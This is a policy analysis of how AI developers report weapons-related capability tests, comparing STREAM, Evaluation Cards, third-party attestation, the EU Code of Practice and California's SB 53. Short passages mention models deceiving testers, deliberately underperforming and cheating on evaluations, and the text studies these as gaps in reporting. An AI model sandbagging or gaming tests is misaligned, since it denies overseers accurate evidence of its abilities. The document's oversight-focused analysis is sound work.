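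Lack of time is a poor explanation for leaving out facts that the testers already have. McCaslin and colleagues wrote model answers for each item in their standard and found that a few sentences were often enough. If time were the main obstacle, gaps should close when companies have more of it. But xAI's late card for Grok 4 was still one of the shortest, and Anthropic's two revisions of the Fable 5 card didn't add the missing run counts.

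Those are only two cases, and the people who could fill the gaps may have moved on to the next model. Readers could judge this explanation better if developers reported, as STREAM recommends, how long their staff had to interpret the results before release. In the standard's example, staff have two weeks. McCaslin and colleagues cite reports of past releases where staff had only hours or days.

### Incentives

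Strong results on ordinary benchmarks attract customers, but risk results don't, and Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risk results could increase a company's liability if someone suffered harm. A missing detail can also make a model look safer, as the missing expert scores did for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Wan and colleagues found that five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked fourth to eighth among the 13 companies in their index. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from leading. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions about a model before building on it.

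This fits the idea that companies disclose as much as someone makes them disclose. But most of the index covers other matters, such as training data and energy use, so it is only indirect evidence about how companies report weapons-related tests. Similarities in size, products and legal exposure could also explain why the five companies ended up next to each other.

Other omissions gained the developers little. Anthropic didn't say how many times Mythos 5 had attempted the long virology tasks, but it still treated the model as having the relevant ability. Meta gave no human comparison for Muse Spark, but it still rated the model high risk without safeguards. Anthropic has also volunteered damaging facts, including its doubts about its own elicitation. A company that left details out only to flatter its models would not have done these things.

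Developers often seem to leave details out because nobody has asked for them. An earlier study that Wan and colleagues cite looked at 16 companies that had promised the US government that they would protect their models' files from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their protections, some for the first time because the index team had asked. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

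OpenAI and Google told the Future of Life Institute how long outside testers had worked and whether they were paid, after leaving most of this out of their system cards. Neither company can have considered the information too dangerous or valuable to release. This kind of omission is easy to fix, though incentives still matter, because a company may answer a public index mainly to avoid a bad grade.

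### Attestation

For details that really must stay private, STREAM relies on attestation, a public statement by an outside body that it has seen and checked what the developer withheld. McCaslin and colleagues describe it in three steps:

1. The developer leaves the sensitive detail out of the card and says that it has done so.
2. It gives the detail to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute.
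3. The third party writes a statement about the detail, which the developer includes in the card.

In an invented example, a developer tells the British and American government institutes, before testing, which results would raise its model's risk rating. The developer then loses no credit under STREAM for leaving this out of its report. Reed and colleagues suggest that a third party could confirm that the testers followed best practice for elicitation.

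Third-party review addresses concerns about misuse and trade secrecy well, because outsiders get a check on the work without seeing the method. It also makes secrecy harder to use as an excuse. But it doesn't relieve time pressure, because it adds another step before release, and it is a poor substitute for publishing details that were never sensitive. For example, the number of questions in a test is more useful than a third party's assurance that there were enough.

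METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come close to attestation in practice. For the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and assessed the scope of the redactions, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were sound, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they were material. For the section on AI research, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. METR also received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR tries to show readers where its conclusions depend on private evidence.

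One remaining problem is who decides when a check is necessary. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires an independent review only if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The first condition is a very high bar, and the second lets Anthropic judge its own redactions. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, still has sections on redactions and external review, but the exact conditions may have changed.

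Outside evaluators may also face limits on what they can publish. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its public evaluation of GPT-5, including details of an "assurance checklist" and longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that developer review was reasonable for a document not meant as robust formal oversight. An attestation is meant to be closer to formal oversight, so a developer's power to edit it would be a more serious problem.

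The text can also change after a third party has checked it. When METR reviewed the AI research section, it expected Anthropic to update the public report with the changes METR had anticipated, though not necessarily in the same words. METR (2026) promised another review if the final changes materially affected its opinions. A developer that revises its card after release would need a similar arrangement, or readers couldn't tell which version the third party had checked.

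An attestation also has the weaknesses of outside testing. STREAM's main text sets no minimum for the third party's time, access or expertise. A third party given four days could truthfully confirm that it had seen the elicitation methods without having had time to find out whether better ones would have raised the score. Even if the check were thorough, other researchers would learn only that the elicitation was good, not how to do it.

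## What should a reporting standard require, and what do current rules require?

Developers often omit details because nobody has asked for them, so the obvious remedy is to request them. STREAM is the most detailed attempt to do this for tests of weapons-related capabilities, but it is voluntary. Rules with legal weight are less specific about test results. The European Union's code lists some of the details a reader needs but has developers send the full report to a regulator. California's law requires developers to publish a report but specifies very little about what it must contain.

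### Fixing what developers report, not what they test

A government could make results more comparable by requiring every developer to run the same tests. But AI tests quickly stop being useful, as OpenAI's old hacking challenges did, and a government would probably take longer than a company to agree on a replacement. Developers could also train their models for a test they knew was coming.

A reporting standard could instead specify what every report must include and let developers choose their own tests. Medical researchers have worked this way since 1996, when a group of them published CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. Under CONSORT, researchers report how many patients took part and how they were assigned to treatments, but they choose which drug to test. Similarly, OpenAI could keep its troubleshooting questions and Anthropic its long virology tasks if both reported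 the number of questions, the number of attempts and how people scored.

Requiring detailed reports rather than particular tests suits a young field, because nobody yet knows which tests best predict real harm. McCaslin and colleagues argue that detailed reports would let outside scientists find the flaws in existing tests and build better ones. If a government mandated specific tests now, it would probably choose some bad ones.

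### How STREAM works

STREAM merges three lists that its lead authors drafted separately, each starting from an earlier checklist by their colleague Luca Righetti. They revised the merged list after comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two real model reports, and the team reworded criteria in response to their feedback.

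The team also wanted to make it hard to comply without telling readers anything, so they asked specific questions rather than vague ones. For example, they asked about the experience of the people who wrote the test questions, not whether a report describes how the test was developed.

The 28 criteria fall into six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat behind the test, the scores that would worry or reassure the developer, and an example question |
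| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, and who or what marked the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to draw out its abilities |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people scored and who they were, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
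| Results interpretation | 5 | The developer's conclusion, what would have changed it, and what the developer expects next |

The criterion on elicitation techniques, on which no card in the 2025 audit earned any credit, shows how the minimum (half a point) differs from full credit (one point):

- **Minimum.** The developer lists the methods it used in each test. It states how it prompted the model, how it sampled answers, whether the model had tools or a scaffold, and whether it had extra training.
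- **Full credit.** The developer describes those methods in a high degree of detail. It explains how it designed the prompts, gives examples if possible, and identifies any training data. It also gives the limits on tokens or time, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

A developer could meet the minimum by writing that it asked for step-by-step answers, kept the best of five, gave the model a literature search tool and did no extra training. The exemplary answer by McCaslin and colleagues is much more detailed. Their invented developer reports that it allowed 16,384 tokens per response, double its normal limit, and 120 seconds instead of the 30 that ordinary users get, and that six full-time researchers spent eight weeks on elicitation.

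A developer can earn full credit on some criteria by admitting that it skipped a step and explaining why. This applies to checking an AI grader against experts and to testing the model under other conditions. The explanation might be poor, but readers could judge it.

Two of the criteria on interpretation go beyond what most cards attempt. One calls for a forecast of how much the model's performance might improve with better tools and prompts over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if anyone can download the model. The longer period makes sense because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already copied.

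The other covers disagreements among staff. In the invented example, three of eight safety team members dissent. One wants a higher risk rating, another wants several more weeks of testing, and the third thinks the model will cross the next threshold within three months. The company sends the dispute to outside experts and briefs its chief executive. Anthropic similarly disclosed the changed answers in its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6.

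To save developers time, McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template of mostly fill-in-the-blank sentences. A developer completes one part once per card, covering the threats, the model versions, the usual elicitation methods and the overall conclusion, and completes the other part for each test.

McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise STREAM and think that extending it beyond ChemBio benchmarks to cyber or AI research would be relatively straightforward. Reed and colleagues did their audit partly to inform later versions. The extension does seem straightforward for sample sizes and baselines, but a cyber version would also have to cover whether anyone was defending the target and how much the testers had told the model about the flaw.

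A reporting standard for uplift trials would need more work. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run these trials and offer only provisional advice. Many interviewees doubted that planning exercises on paper are a good proxy for a real attack. They also said that laboratory trials are more realistic when participants can choose their own method, but that supplying equipment for only one method is more affordable. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers report how they chose the task, and suggest CONSORT as a guide for the rest of the report.

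Under this standard, a report that falls short on any criterion doesn't give outsiders enough information to scrutinise it. The cards for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all fall short because none includes an example question from its ChemBio tests.

### Where STREAM is too lenient

STREAM gives full credit for meeting "all or most" of its requirements beyond the minimum, so a developer could leave out the token limit and still get full marks for elicitation. That seems too generous, because the Future of Life Institute recorded no token budget for any company's ChemBio tests.

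McCaslin and colleagues use a table of invented results to show what such an omission could hide. The model in their example averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with a better scaffold. It scores 63.7% with the scaffold, more tokens and the best of five answers. If the developer treated any score below 60% as reassuring, its choice of test conditions would determine whether the result counted as reassuring.

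The number of runs isn't part of the minimum either, so a reader may not know whether a confidence interval comes from two runs or fifty. A stricter version could move both the token limit and the number of runs into the minimum.

### Two proposals with a wider scope

*Evaluation Cards*, the 2026 project by Ghosh and colleagues, uses software to gather results that companies and outsiders have already published, instead of asking developers to fill in a form. A website flags what is missing. Ghosh and colleagues chose this design because checklists duplicate work and few people have adopted them. They based the list of topics on 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

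The website issues four kinds of signal, which show whether someone could re-run the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. It gives no grades or pass marks.

Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to re-run the test. The token limit was missing from 95.6%. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published results. The developers supplied none of the basic settings, while the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of them.

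Most of these are ordinary benchmarks, so the figures don't measure reporting on weapons tests. But they may help explain why reports on weapons tests lack the same details. A developer that omits the token limit when reporting a maths test isn't doing so to protect the public, so it may well omit the limit for a biology test out of habit too.

The Canadian government published guidance from the AAIMES Network, a short statement of principles for anyone who evaluates AI. It recommends that evaluators be open by default, disclose more for riskier systems, and declare any relationship with the developer. STREAM covers the last point only in part. The table compares the three on the items that matter most for interpreting a score.

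| | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Ghosh and colleagues (Evaluation Cards) | AAIMES Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Version, safeguards and methods; token limits and settings among the elements for full credit | Temperature and token limit; also the scaffold, plan and limits when the model acts in steps | Version, temperature and prompts |
| Baselines | Human scores and details of the people, or a reason for having none and an alternative | A topic in the general framework | No item on human scores; comparison with other models to show whether a test has become too easy |
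| Sample size | Number of questions in the minimum; number of runs for full credit | Not among the basic settings for a re-run | No separate item; as much detail about the dataset as is safe |
| Uncertainty | An interval or similar measure, with its confidence level | A warning when scores from different sources differ by more than 5%, with no allowance for chance | Confidence intervals in almost all cases |

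Only STREAM covers all four items in detail. The 5% rule in Evaluation Cards will sometimes raise false alarms on small tests. Suppose two testers give the same model the same 100 questions, and its chances of solving them are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. By chance alone, their scores would differ by more than five points about a third of the time.

The United States has its own voluntary guidance, which developers can ignore without penalty. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted practices for automated benchmark tests. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers choosing and running a benchmark, then analysing and reporting the results. AAIMES Network also points evaluators to a report template from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

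### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, including those from weapons and cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is optional, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. Companies that don't follow it can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026.

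In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a company must write a "Model Report" before it puts a model on the European market. For each evaluation that matters to the risk, the report must describe

- how the company ran and scored the test, and what the tasks were;
- how it elicited the model's abilities;
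- how the scores compare with human baselines "where applicable", and across model versions and test settings;
- at least five random samples of what went into the model and what came out;
- the access and resources that the company's own testers and any outside testers had.

The random samples are a stronger requirement than STREAM's single example, because the company can't pick an unusually easy question. The AI Office, the Commission body that receives the report, can also ask for more. The item on resources would cover much of what system cards leave out about outside testing, such as how long the testers had.

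The company must also justify its decision to release the model, describing its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. This is similar to McCaslin and colleagues' request that developers say which results would have changed their conclusion. But the Code covers events after release, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable, and doesn't explicitly require the company to name the test scores that would have stopped the release. If one of the foreseeable conditions occurs, the company must update the report. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, and include a list of changes.

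Unlike STREAM, the Code also regulates the tests themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match what potential attackers could do. The suggested measures include fine-tuning, but the institute's 2026 notes don't record any company using it to bring out dangerous abilities. Companies must also limit the chance that a model deceives its testers.

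The list of contents for the Model Report doesn't include the number of questions, the number of runs or a confidence interval. It refers to uncertainties, but only about how people will use the model. A regulator could reasonably argue that a description of how the company "conducted" a test must include the test's size, but a company could just as easily leave it out and wait for the regulator to ask.

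Companies must send the AI Office an unredacted report, unless national security law requires redactions. The Office may let a company that acts in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the company must supply an interim version that gives its reasons for release and describes any changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim version doesn't have to include the test results, so the Office may receive the company's reasons up to three weeks before the results.

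The Code entitles the public to much less information than the AI Office. It calls for companies to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive material from it. If Google followed the Code, the AI Office should have a report that describes the ChemBio tests missing from the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, with at least five random samples from each, but nobody else can check this.

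### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a "transparency report" on its website when it releases a new one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require the report to cover elicitation methods, human baselines, sample sizes or uncertainty, so a few vague paragraphs might well comply.

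| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Description required; methods must be at least state of the art | Not specified |
| Baselines | Human comparison where applicable | Not specified |
| Sample size | Not named | Not specified |
| Uncertainty | Not named for test scores | Not specified |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office, without redactions | The public |
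| What the public sees | A summary, where necessary | The whole report, apart from redactions |

SB 53 lets companies redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. McCaslin and colleagues want the same statement from developers that withhold a detail, though SB 53 doesn't require an outside body to confirm it.

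The law could also give a voluntary standard some legal force. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't. A company that wrote STREAM into its framework would therefore be legally required to follow it, which gives cautious companies a reason to leave it out.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will require large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither requirement would make developers disclose how many questions were in a test.

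### Do reporting checklists work?

Medicine has the longest experience with reporting checklists. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 50 studies of how completely researchers had reported 16,604 randomised trials. Journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist had more complete reporting than journals that didn't on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five.

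The largest gain was in reporting how researchers kept the next patient's treatment group secret from the staff enrolling patients. Staff who know the next assignment can steer healthier patients towards one treatment, so readers need this detail to trust a trial. In endorsing journals, 45% of trials reported it adequately, compared with 22% in other journals. The checklist may therefore have doubled the rate, but most trials in endorsing journals still did not report it adequately.

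The checklist probably didn't cause all of that difference. Journals that endorse CONSORT may already have had stricter editors, and fewer than one in ten of the studies adjusted for such differences. But endorsement could mean only a line in a journal's instructions to authors, so the comparison may understate how much a journal could improve reporting by refusing incomplete papers.

A closer precedent for AI is the reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, introduced in 2019. McCaslin and colleagues call it perhaps the most successful reporting standard in machine learning, and other conferences have adopted similar checklists. A voluntary standard for system cards would probably have less effect than these checklists, unless a regulator, a large customer or the companies' own frameworks made it binding. A conference can reject a paper, but no editor has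 to approve what a developer publishes on its own website.

### The case against a standard

Some critics worry that a complete form can make a weak test look respectable. Brundage and colleagues argue that openness alone can't create justified trust, because many details have to stay confidential and the rest take expertise to interpret. They warn that even the rigorous outside audits they propose could become a "checkbox exercise". This warning applies even more to a form that the developer fills in itself.

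Readers who look only at the total score do face this danger, but STREAM also makes weak tests easier to spot. A developer that runs a 33-question test once, with default prompts and no human comparison, would have to report all of that. At present it can report only the score, so the weak test looks no worse than a strong one. A standard gives developers some reason to improve a test before they have to describe it.

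A standard offers less protection against false answers. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. The random samples in the EU's Code are a partial check, because a regulator can compare them with the company's description of the test. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Neither measure would necessarily catch a company that ran a test properly and then left it out of its report. Catching that would require access to the company's internal records, which Brundage and colleagues propose giving to auditors.

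A fixed list also goes out of date. STREAM appeared in August 2025, and none of its criteria deals directly with cheating or with models that underperform on purpose. Within a year, METR could not produce a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended so heavily on how it counted cheating. A developer seeking full credit under STREAM would have to mention such a scoring choice, but nothing in the list would prompt it to look for cheating.

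AAIMES Network adds that rigid formats can encourage companies to game them or discourage better methods. Revising the list often would address this. CONSORT has been updated three times, in 2001, 2010 and 2025, which is far too slow for AI. A short list of facts that matter for every test, such as the number of questions and the token limit, would stay current longer than a long one. Newer concerns, such as cheating, could then go in a section revised every year.

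Cost is a fair concern for small developers, mainly because evaluation work such as recruiting 15 experts for a baseline is expensive, while reporting details such as the number of questions costs nothing. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let developers behind the frontier compare their model with a stronger one instead of with experts. The European Commission lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail, and SB 53 exempts developers with lower revenue from summarising their risk assessments.

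A company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is, because a small company could release a highly capable model for anyone to download. It would make more sense to scale reporting to the model's abilities and how the company releases it, as AAIMES Network suggests by tying disclosure to risk.

The hardest objection to answer is that reporting different tests in the same way doesn't make their scores comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their virus shell tests well enough for readers to see that the scores can't be compared. Following STREAM would have prevented a false comparison here, but it couldn't have made the scores comparable.

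A common test would help only if everyone ran it the same way, and the diverging scores that Ghosh and colleagues found suggest that testers often don't. The most practical solution may be for one outside tester to give every company's model the same questions under the same conditions. SecureBio already runs the Virology Capabilities Test on models from both OpenAI and Google. A standard could ask developers to report the outside tester's result beside their own, with the date and model version, and to explain any large difference between the two.
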